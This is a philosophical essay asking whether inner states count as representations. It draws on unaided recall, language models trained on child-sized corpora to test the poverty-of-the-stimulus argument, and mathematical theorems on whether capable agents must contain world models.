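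Dreaming is an awkward example for both sides because the second step of the poverty argument requires a right answer that the subject reliably gets, and dreams usually have no right answer. Unaided recall is a much better example. Suppose a woman in a dark room is asked for the seven-digit telephone number of her childhood home. The question prompts her to answer, but it contains none of the digits, and her chance of guessing them is one in ten million. Her neighbour hears the same question and gives a different number, and both are right, so the information must have been in each of them.

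Facchin replies to the case of unaided recall that the argument never required the environment always to supply enough information. This is consistent, but it concedes that the environment sometimes supplies too little, which is what the defender of the challenge needs. These exceptions are common, since people remember names, routes and promises without prompts every day. Whether the stored number is a representation is again a separate question, but there is more evidence here than in the case of the wasp. The woman can recite the digits backwards, add them up, or notice that a shop's number differs from hers by one. A single stored state, used in all these ways because it corresponds to the number, explains these abilities far better than a separate habit for each.

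Facchin also discusses what the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues call the "representational pull", the feeling that there must be some inner record. If people feel the pull because they can't imagine an alternative, arguments can't be expected to remove it. If they feel it because they study the agent in isolation, they have left out the information in the agent's surroundings. Facchin argues that the feeling isn't evidence in either case, and that by Morgan's canon the burden of proof stays with whoever posits the representation.

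The canon is a good reason not to credit the wasp with a memory of every site. It has less force against a representation of the telephone number, because it favours a simpler explanation only where that explanation is adequate, and a bare association between the question and the answer doesn't explain how the woman can recite the digits backwards. As with the macaques, an associative explanation also isn't automatically free of representations. Facchin infers that it is, because researchers on animal minds contrast "merely associative" processes with cognitive ones. But whatever links the question to those seven digits may itself be a representation of the kind the canon was supposed to make unnecessary.

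## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument and language models trained on limited text

Children come to follow grammatical rules that the speech around them barely illustrates, and Chomsky concludes that they must be born with part of their knowledge of grammar. Researchers can now test this version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument on neural networks, because they can control every word that a network learns from.

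### From Skinner to yes-no questions

In the 1950s, many American psychologists tried to explain behaviour entirely by a history of stimuli and rewards. B. F. Skinner extended this approach to language in his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*. On his account, a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some property of the painting, roughly as a trained rat responds to a light by pressing a bar. Chomsky replied in a 1959 review that the person could just as well have said the painting hung too low or clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner could match a property to each remark only after hearing it, so his account predicted nothing. Chomsky also pointed out that people produce and understand sentences they have never heard. If neither the stimulus nor past rewards settle what someone says, an explanation has to include the speaker's inner organisation. The review did much to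 bring that idea back into psychology.

The standard example of the argument came later. To turn "The baby is asleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. At least two rules describe this:

- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "has") to the front.
- **Structural rule:** move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The rules produce the same question from almost every sentence a child hears. The results differ when a relative clause comes before the main auxiliary, as in "The girl who is singing can swim." The structural rule gives "Can the girl who is singing swim?", while the linear rule gives "Is the girl who singing can swim?"

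In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that less than 0.1 percent of the sentences children hear show which rule is correct. Yet children seldom follow the linear rule. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged about three to four and a half formed 38 percent of such questions correctly, and older children, up to almost six, formed 80 percent correctly. Most of their mistakes still fitted a structural rule, such as repeating the main auxiliary ("Can the girl who is singing can swim?").

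Chomsky's explanation is that children have an innate bias towards structural rules. But children may still hear many examples of a rare type of sentence. Ten million words of speech to children contain about two million sentences, so a type that made up only 0.1 percent of them would occur 2,000 times. Other sentences may also help indirectly. A child who hears "she" used in place of "the girl who is singing" has some evidence that these words form a unit.

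### Networks trained on what children hear

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on what the evidence available to a child supports, which has always been hard to show. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, suggest that neural networks can help. If a powerful general learner is given the input a child receives and doesn't find the right rule, that input is probably too poor for a learner without further biases.

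Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *How poor is the stimulus?*. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time) to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of speech to North American children, which is near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard. Then they gave each network six versions of a question and recorded which one it rated most probable. Two of the six had the main auxiliary at the front and an intact relative clause. One of these was correct, and the other repeated the main auxiliary, as children sometimes do. The LSTMs rated one of these two highest only 26 percent of the time and the transformers 27 percent, below the 33 percent expected from random choice. The version rated highest most often mixed the two rules, as in "Is the girl who is singing swim?"

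In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions taken from speech to children. The networks nearly always began ordinary new questions with the right word. When the linear and structural rules gave different results, the networks followed the linear rule more often. For some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule, and usually put the same word first wherever it had stood in the statement. So a network can capture the statistics of its training text very well and still generalise differently from a child.

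Yang and colleagues extended the test to four constructions and up to 100 million words, mixing transcribed speech with stories and simple written English. Besides yes-no questions, they tested:

- **Islands**, phrases that a question word cannot come out of. "Who did Ann leave after Ben thanked?" is ungrammatical for this reason.
- **Binding**, the rule that makes "himself" wrong in "The king said the queen admires himself."
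- **"Wanna"**, which can replace "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?"

Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with a similar ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The last column shows scores for GPT-2, an older model of similar design trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Construction | 10M words (%) | 30M (%) | 50M (%) | 100M (%) | GPT-2 (%) |
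|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 67.9 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 53.4 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 64.9 | 61.5 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

The transformers learned a good deal about three of the constructions but almost nothing about questions, even with ten times as much text. On binding, they scored 73 percent after training on 100 million words, while six-year-olds, who have heard fewer words, scored 89 percent in an earlier study. These comparisons are rough because the children acted sentences out or produced them, whereas the networks only had to rate one sentence above another. GPT-2 probably scored poorly on "wanna" because the word rarely appears in written text.

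It is unclear whether the kind of text matters. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored about 59 to 61 percent on questions, better than those trained on child-like text, but Yang and colleagues concluded from their statistical analysis that the child-like text gave the advantage.

### Learning without direct examples

Researchers can also delete the decisive sentences from the training text and test whether a network still learns the rule. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the unusual construction in "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural noun. They removed every instance of it from a human-scale amount of training text, and the networks still learned something about the construction, apparently by generalising from related phrases such as "a few days".

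Yang and colleagues also removed the direct evidence for their constructions. Transformers trained on 50 million words then scored 65.1 percent on binding, compared with 62.1 percent when the evidence was left in, so they must have learned what they knew about binding from other sentences. We can't conclude much about yes-no questions from the same comparison, because the scores were close to chance either way. Indirect evidence can therefore be enough to learn part of a rule, though this doesn't show that it is enough for every rule. Counting only the decisive sentences thus underestimates the evidence in the input.

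### The BabyLM rounds

Most work on child-scale training now centers on BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, explain that the competition uses this scale because children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

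A common test in the competition is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs covering many parts of English grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from the first three rounds and related studies. The best model, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence in 81 percent of pairs after training on 10 million words and in 86 percent after 100 million. In tests by BLiMP's creators, individual people scored close to 90 percent, and the group's combined answers scored 96 percent.

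Progress since then has been uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third round received 32 models. In the 10-million-word track, the winner averaged 58.3 on the language tasks, slightly above the 57.3 of the previous year's method. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's method, which averaged 63.0, and the best scored 58.4. The fourth round added a track for several languages, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in that track in May 2026 was 80.75 percent, with about 100 million words of training text.

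Chomsky's argument concerns rare constructions, and BLiMP tests many common ones, so a high score is also weaker evidence about the argument than it looks. Most of the networks have an advantage over children because they are trained on the same text several times. The third round allowed up to ten passes, so a network with a budget of 100 million words could process a billion.

### What the results mean for innate knowledge

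Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, argues that these models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" from Chomsky's school. The models learn grammar from text without anyone building the rules in. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald defended the models' relevance more cautiously in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They think linguists shouldn't dismiss the models, because the models learn nontrivial linguistic structure. They also think linguists' ideas about structure shouldn't be thrown out just because engineers built the models without them.

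Piantadosi is right to reject the strongest form of Chomsky's position, that no general learner could acquire grammar from text at all. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on every part of their test, including yes-no questions. But that model was trained on vastly more language than any child hears, probably including linguists' discussions of these same sentences. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about what a child can learn from a child's input, and models trained on a similar amount of language do much worse. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the argument nor prove it.

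Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested two harder constructions. One is a question with two gaps, such as "What did Ann cook and Ben eat?" Filling only the second gap makes it ungrammatical, as in "What did Ann cook and Ben eat soup?" Networks trained on the same child-directed speech as Yedetore and colleagues' networks performed barely above chance on these constructions. The networks improved when the researchers added examples to the training text, which shows that they could handle the constructions to some extent but had too little evidence in the original text to learn them.

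Defenders of general learning can reply that children hear tone of voice as well as words, see what people are talking about and interact with them, and that any of these might reveal how words group together. Vision can't be essential, since blind children learn language too, but the other differences remain. The realism of the text also matters puzzlingly little. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. They suggest that networks and children may learn in quite different ways, in which case we can infer less from a network's failure about what a child could do.

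Even if children do need a stronger bias than a standard transformer has, the bias may not be a grammar. Yang and colleagues tried three additions to a small transformer trained on 10 million words: steering its attention by the distance between words in a sentence diagram, early practice on nested brackets, and a temporary preference for recent words, to imitate a young child's short memory. The diagrams helped with questions and binding but not with islands, which improved when the researchers combined the brackets with the short memory. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes a transformer with an added stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The stack biases the network towards nested structures, such as clauses inside clauses, but contains no rule about auxiliaries. With it, the transformer usually produced whole questions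 by the structural rule, unlike a plain transformer.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that learners need some bias that standard networks lack, at least if they learn language from words alone. It doesn't favour innate knowledge of grammar, let alone of English-style question rules, over a general tendency to find nested structure.

### Innate knowledge and represented structure

If a plain network trained on about as many words as a child hears formed every question correctly, this would seriously weaken the case for innate grammar, but it would not show whether the network represented grammatical structure. Where an ability comes from and how it works are separate questions. The learner that can only fit straight lines has a built-in bias that it doesn't represent. The woman who knows her old telephone number had to learn it, and she very probably represents it. Piantadosi rejects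 innate grammar but still says that language models include representations of syntactic structure.

Linguists use yes-no questions to support conclusions about both innateness and inner structure, so the two are easy to confuse. The rarity of the decisive sentences is evidence about innateness. The argument for inner structure starts from adults' judgements about which questions are acceptable. According to *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), the best explanation of these judgements assumes that words form units, such as "the girl who is singing". This argument doesn't depend on how anyone learned the language, so it applies equally to a network that makes the same judgements.

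A network's success might even make the question more pressing. The main auxiliary is an abstract target in Clark and Toribio's sense, because it can be different words, such as "can" or "has", and can appear in different positions, such as third or tenth. A network that reliably finds it has to rework its input, and if nobody built in a way to do that, the network must have learned one in training. But a system can rework its input without representing anything, as the staircase lamp shows.

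Correct answers don't guarantee that a network relies on structure, either. Yedetore and colleagues point out that a network could pass their test by moving the *last* auxiliary to the front. That rule would turn "The girl can see that the boy is singing" into "Is the girl can see that the boy singing?" A further test using such sentences could expose the rule, but another shortcut might pass that test too.

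### Inner states that track structure

Researchers have therefore started to look inside the networks. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied sentences in which a phrase has moved and left a gap. In "What did the student read?", the object of "read" comes at the front, and nothing marks the empty place after the verb. "The book, the student read" has the same kind of gap, but this construction is much rarer. They asked whether a network uses the same inner state for both.

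They used a transformer trained on 100 million words of BabyLM text, along with copies saved earlier in training. For each layer and word position, they searched for one direction in the activations that distinguished sentences with a moved phrase from those without. They then copied the value along that direction from a sentence with a moved phrase into one without. If the network uses this value, it should now predict that the sentence ends after the verb, rather than predicting an object such as "him".

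The network's predictions did shift in this way, and the shift grew as the network was trained on more text. The best intervention changed the odds by a factor of about 20 after 10 million words and around 3,000 after about 50 million. Directions found with one construction also worked on the other, though less well. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) had already reported shared structure across seven such constructions in a much larger model.

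This is fairly good evidence of an inner state that tracks part of a sentence's structure and affects what the network does next. It isn't conclusive, because Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may have influenced the results, and the state might partly track an upcoming full stop or question mark. Their study also shows why the question of innateness needs a separate answer from the question of representation. They find a partly shared inner state in a network without built-in grammar, yet they argue that children need language-specific biases, because children show sensitivity to these gaps at about 18 months, long before they have heard 50 million words.

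Other experiments use artificial training text so that researchers know its structure exactly. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training tasks to find out why transformers sometimes adopt the structural rule even though their training data fit the linear rule equally well. Yang and colleagues later attributed an improvement to next-word prediction. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that transformers trained on an artificial grammar come to mimic a parsing algorithm that works out how words group into phrases from the words inside and outside each group. Researchers do not yet know how the networks encode these groups.

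Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 79 transformers on artificial questions that fitted both the linear and the structural rule, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. The networks fell into two groups, one for each rule. The researchers also examined the networks' attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words a transformer draws on at each step. Some heads picked out the main auxiliary, and their presence predicted that a network would follow the structural rule on new sentences. But disabling these heads didn't change the networks' behaviour on those sentences.

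In a similar experiment, 270 networks could learn either to count opening and closing brackets or to check that they were properly nested. The string ")(" has one of each but isn't properly nested. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting usually checked for it, but removing those heads showed that some had made the network less likely to do so.

An attention head that tracks the main auxiliary but doesn't affect the answer is not an internal representation in the relevant sense, because it doesn't guide behaviour. It may be a by-product of the mechanism that produces the answer elsewhere in the network. Alternatively, several parts may do the same job, so that losing one doesn't visibly change the network's behaviour. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to disable the possible substitutes as well and see whether the network stops following the structural rule.

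## Mathematical results on whether capable agents must contain a model of the world

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that any agent that performs well enough must contain a world model, meaning information from which one can predict how its surroundings will behave. Such a proof could cover agents of every design, including networks whose inner states no one has studied. If a world model had to take the form of an internal representation, anti-representationalism would be false of every capable agent.

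### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that capable agents must contain a model of the world is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). It concluded that modelling is a necessary part of regulation, and that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by the entropy of the outcomes,

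H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes spread out. Take a greenhouse that is hot on half of all days and cold on the rest, with a vent that can be open or shut. Opening the vent on a hot day or shutting it on a cold one gives 20 degrees, and the opposite responses give 35 or 10. A regulator that opens the vent exactly when the greenhouse is hot always gets 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. One that tosses a coin gets all three temperatures, with an entropy of 1.5 bits.

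Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring the response that leads to the more common one, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the outcome stays the same. If we remove this unnecessary variation, each state has exactly one response. Conant and Ashby call this rule from states to responses a model of the system.

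In the greenhouse example, the "model" is the rule "open when hot, shut when cold", which can't be used to predict tomorrow's temperature. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copied the system's state would also count as a model, as would one that always responded in the same way, if that were optimal. The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also wrong, since they acknowledge that regulators with unnecessary variation in their responses can be just as successful without being models. Their proof also describes the regulator by its response to each state, as if it could see the state directly, so the regulator never has to infer anything hidden.

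Low entropy also doesn't mean that the outcome is good. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader imagined a regulator that does nothing while the streets reliably fill with rubbish. It achieves minimal entropy and so counts as a good regulator. Wentworth replied that one can choose the outcome variable so that minimising its entropy maximises whatever one values, but conceded that the 1970 proof doesn't work with this construction. The theorem therefore shows little more than that the best regulator never needs to respond at random.

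### Beliefs supplied by an observer

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different notion of model and prove a result that covers every good regulator in their framework. Each of the agent's states fixes an action, and the sensor reading that follows moves the agent to its next state. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of good combinations that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

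A simple thermostat has two states, on and off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature and switches on at 19 degrees or below, switches off at 21 or above, and stays as it is at 20. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the thermostat on, it warms to 21, cools to 19, and repeats forever. The room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off.

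When the thermostat is on, an observer can therefore interpret it as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs also change consistently. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 degrees would expect 20 or 21 after a minute of heating. If they then read 21, they would know that it was 21, which fits the thermostat's new belief that it is 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow a belief to be vaguer than the evidence permits, as if the agent had forgotten a detail. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator in this way.

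The interpretation depends on the observer's choices. An observer who accepts any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees can keep the same two beliefs, but can also choose a larger set of combinations. With the larger set, the thermostat in its on state believes only that the room is between 15 and 24 degrees. Nothing in the thermostat makes either interpretation correct. The observer also decides where the agent ends and what it is trying to do.

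The model can also be trivial. An observer can attribute an elaborate belief about the door to a doorstop, but the belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. In their view, simple robots and simulated creatures that seem to manage without a model have either a trivial one or one somewhere between the doorstop's and the detective's.

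This answers the apparent counterexamples, but it also makes the theorem useless against anti-representationalists. They can agree that an observer may describe a thermostat as having beliefs, just as they can agree that a dog believes a walk is coming. Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. But because the theorem also applies to doorstops, it can't show that a system contains something that stands in for its surroundings.

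### General agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a much stricter definition of a world model in *General agents contain world models*. Their world model estimates the environment's actual transition probabilities. For any state s and action a, it gives, to within a stated error, the probability that taking a in s leads to each possible next state s′.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent is a policy, meaning a fixed rule that picks an action given a goal and the history so far. How it was built or trained doesn't matter.

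The simplest goals are to bring something about now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may also have to achieve several goals in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is called its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault, so it has to judge which is more likely to work.

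The agent needn't be perfect. Its competence is described by a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible robot succeeds 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

Suppose a robot stands before a machine with a lever, and each pull releases a ball with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know this number can discover it by giving the robot goals with two alternatives. Either it raises its left arm, then pulls the lever ten times and gets at most k balls, or it raises its right arm, then pulls ten times and gets more than k. The chance of exactly r balls is

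[10! / (r! (10 − r)!)] × 0.3^r × 0.7^(10 − r)

Adding up these chances gives the best first move for each k:

| k | At most k balls | More than k balls | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right arm |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right arm |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left arm |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left arm |

As the experimenter increases k from zero, an optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the number of pulls gives an estimate of 0.3. The experimenter only needs to know which arm the robot would raise, so nobody has to pull the lever. The estimate is exactly right by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35.

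A robot with δ = 0.2 would also have to switch at k = 3. If it raised its left arm at k = 2, its chance of success would be 0.38, which is less than 80 percent of 0.62. With δ = 0.4 it could switch at k = 2, and the estimate would be 0.2.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error for a transition with true probability P is never more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pulls correspond to a depth of 21, since the robot must raise an arm once, then pull the lever and get a particular result ten times. For an optimal robot and P = 0.3, the bound on the error is about 0.145. With 1,000 pulls it falls to about 0.015. Even a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would have an error of at most 0.046 with 1,000 pulls. With so many pulls, one alternative is nearly always far more likely than the other, so even a poor robot must usually choose the right one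 to achieve that rate.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability if it pursues only one-step goals. Suppose a robot faces two levers and wants a ball from its next pull. It needs to know which lever is more likely to release a ball, but not how likely either is. If it chooses the left lever, that lever's probability could be anything, since the right lever's could be equal or lower.

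They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The researchers had built an explicit model into these agents, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that agents designed without one acquire it.

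### Random choices, hidden states and uneven abilities

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The proof requires this limit because a robot that always chose which arm to raise by coin toss would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the lever.

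Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The robot might have to choose between getting a ball on the first pull and getting no balls in the first s pulls. With P = 0.3, the chance of no balls is 0.34 for three pulls and 0.24 for four, so an optimal robot chooses no balls when s = 3 and a ball on the first pull when s = 4. Those two choices alone place P between about 0.28 and 0.32.

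The extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe doesn't show that agents with limited senses must keep track of what they can't see. The goals still concern the real state of the environment, even when the agent can't see it. A robot in total darkness could raise an arm and then move at random until it had pulled the lever ten times. There is no time limit, so this strategy is as good as any other, and the robot only needs to choose the correct arm. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and notes that an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities.

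Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is reasonably good at every goal up to some depth. They prove that an imperfect agent that responds only to the current state and its goal will violate any given regret bound if goals can be deep enough. This makes the assumption less realistic for long tasks, though it doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, which concerns a fixed depth. They therefore test an agent one transition at a time and bound the error only for transitions that pass.

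In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these lay at transitions that had passed the test. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. The experimenter must know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, before running the test, so the test can confirm what an agent has learned but can't be used to discover an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent, so behaviour alone is a poor guide to what an incompetent agent has learned.

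### From an extractable model to an inner state

Richens and colleagues set their theorem against Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, with some justification. The robot must raise an arm before it pulls the lever, so it can't wait to see how many balls come out. The future pulls are an absent target, and looking at the machine again doesn't help if nothing visible shows how often it releases a ball.

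But the theorem doesn't establish where the information is. Suppose the machine has a label that reads "30 percent", and the robot can read labels and do the arithmetic. The experimenter would still recover 0.3 from the robot's choices, although the number was on the machine. The robot would be using information from its surroundings, as Benedetta did when she followed signs to the cathedral in Milan.

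Even when all the information is in the agent, it needn't take the form of a state that stands in for the probability. A robot could consult a list of eleven entries that assigns the right arm to k = 0, 1 and 2 and the left arm to k = 3 to 10. The experimenter can work out 0.3 from the point where the entries change, but the robot doesn't, because it looks up one entry at a time. Bechtel holds that representation requires a user, among other things, and here the only user of the probability is the experimenter.

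Such a list isn't a far-fetched exception to the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires competence only at a small subset of goals, about n for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so at ten goals for each, a list of 20,000 first moves would be enough, along with a routine for returning to the right place and repeating the right action. Whoever or whatever compiled the list needed information about the environment, but the agent that uses it needs only the list and the routine.

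Richens and colleagues accept part of this, writing that they have proved the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They also say that a network's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine what the policy does. That is correct if "encode" means that someone could calculate the probabilities from the activations and their effects. It doesn't follow that some pattern of activations varies with the probability of a ball and thereby guides the robot's choices. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. An anti-representationalist can accept that an agent has a world model in that sense.

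### Assumptions that would narrow the gap

A limit on the agent's size would rule out some lists of stored answers. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 10^180 goals that offer a choice between two sequences of three steps. No physical agent could store a separate answer for each, so an agent that did well at all of them would have to generate its answers from something much smaller. A stored set of transition probabilities and a way of calculating from them is an obvious candidate. But none of these theorems limits the agent's size, and none shows that every compact solution would have this form.

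Generalization from few examples would also be evidence that the robot isn't using a list, since a list has no answer for a goal that isn't on it. Suppose the robot has practised only with goals about getting at most k balls. It must now choose between getting two balls from two pulls, with a chance of 0.09, and getting none from seven pulls, with a chance of 0.08. If it chose correctly in many new cases like this, the best explanation would be that it used one estimate of the lever's probability in both kinds of task. The theorems don't cover this either, because their assumptions are about what the finished agent can do and don't include how much practice it needed. The same is true of an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, mentioned by Richens and colleagues, about what an agent must have learned if it can adapt to many changes in its environment.

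Researchers have proved more about agents with limited memory. Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by adding a delay. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary of it, and later receives one of many possible tasks. The summary must contain as little information as possible while still allowing the best decision in every task. The tasks must be varied enough that whenever two sets of data support different conclusions about the system, at least one task calls for different decisions. Wentworth proves that, under these conditions, the summary must correspond exactly to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's possible states, given the data.

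For example, a gambler watches ten flips of a bent coin and will later accept or refuse a bet on the next flip, at odds not yet announced. There are 1,024 possible sequences. If the gambler started with no idea of the coin's bias, only the number of heads matters, so a minimal memory has to treat all sequences with the same number of heads alike. It also has to distinguish between different numbers of heads, because some odds would be worth accepting after seven heads, for instance, but not after six. The memory therefore has eleven states, one for each possible number of heads.

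This comes much closer to an internal representation than the list does. The gambler's memory stands in for past flips in guiding the bet, and it belongs to a range of states that correspond to different degrees of bias, so it seems to meet Haugeland's conditions. But the result relies on two very strong assumptions, since real agents neither make perfect decisions nor store the least information possible.

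Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the demand for perfection. The agent bets on what it will observe later, may choose at random, and needs only a low regret on average over a specified collection of bets. Suppose two equally common histories call for opposite bets, and the right bet wins with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with 0.2. An agent that bets wrongly a fraction w of the time then has a regret of

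w × (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75w

An agent with an average regret of 0.03 can therefore bet wrongly only 4 percent of the time. If its memory were the same after both histories, it would bet wrongly half the time and have a regret of 0.375. So its memory must usually differ after the two histories. This extends the argument about the corridor with a light at one end to many possible bets and to imperfect agents.

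The variety of bets matters because a lasting difference could produce one correct response without representing anything, as the bent axle did in the corridor. A single accident of this kind is much less likely to produce correct responses to a hundred different bets. Nayebi also shows that, under further minimality assumptions, two agents whose regret approaches zero must draw the same distinctions between histories, though they may encode them differently. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its tasks never test.

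These results about memory concern information from earlier observations that the agent still needs. The robot at the lever needs no such memory, because it sees the whole state of its environment. It has to know a fixed fact about the machine, which a trained network would normally store in its weights. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, readers suggested treating the training data as the early observations and the weights as the summary. Wentworth agreed that this could work for most kinds of network but said that each would need a careful set-up, which the post doesn't provide. The proof would also require the weights to store no more than the tasks demand, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

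## What makes an inner state a representation, and whether weights qualify

A robot's choices can reveal how often a lever releases a ball even if no state inside the robot stands in for that probability. To find out whether a network contains such a state, researchers need to know what the state would have to do. In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey imagines a biologist who calls an organ a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says that it soaks up a chemical. Pumps move material from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge. Ramsey thinks that people who study the mind often make a similar mistake. They call an inner state a representation but describe a relay, which one thing switches on and which then switches on another.

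Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to say what a state must do in a physical system to count as a representation. The state has to explain behaviour by standing for something. Viruses explain illness, but they do so by infecting cells, so calling them "representations" would add nothing to the theory of disease.

Explaining where a state's content comes from doesn't meet the challenge either. A compass needle carries information about north because the earth's magnetic field turns it. But it works as a representation because a hiker reads it and changes course, and someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people use compasses this way.

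A hiker can read a compass needle, but there is no hiker inside a brain or a network. If we put a small reader there who understands the needle, we explain one mind by means of another. If we require too little of the reader, nearly everything becomes a representation. Ramsey illustrates this with a definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, under which X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. By this definition, a cold beer designates an earlier meal for the stomach that takes it in, because what the stomach does next depends on what its owner has already eaten.

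### States that track and states that map

On one popular account, a state represents a condition if that condition reliably causes it. Ramsey calls such states receptors. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* mentions cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism a Venus flytrap uses to detect prey. A unit in a language model that switches on for French text would also be a receptor.

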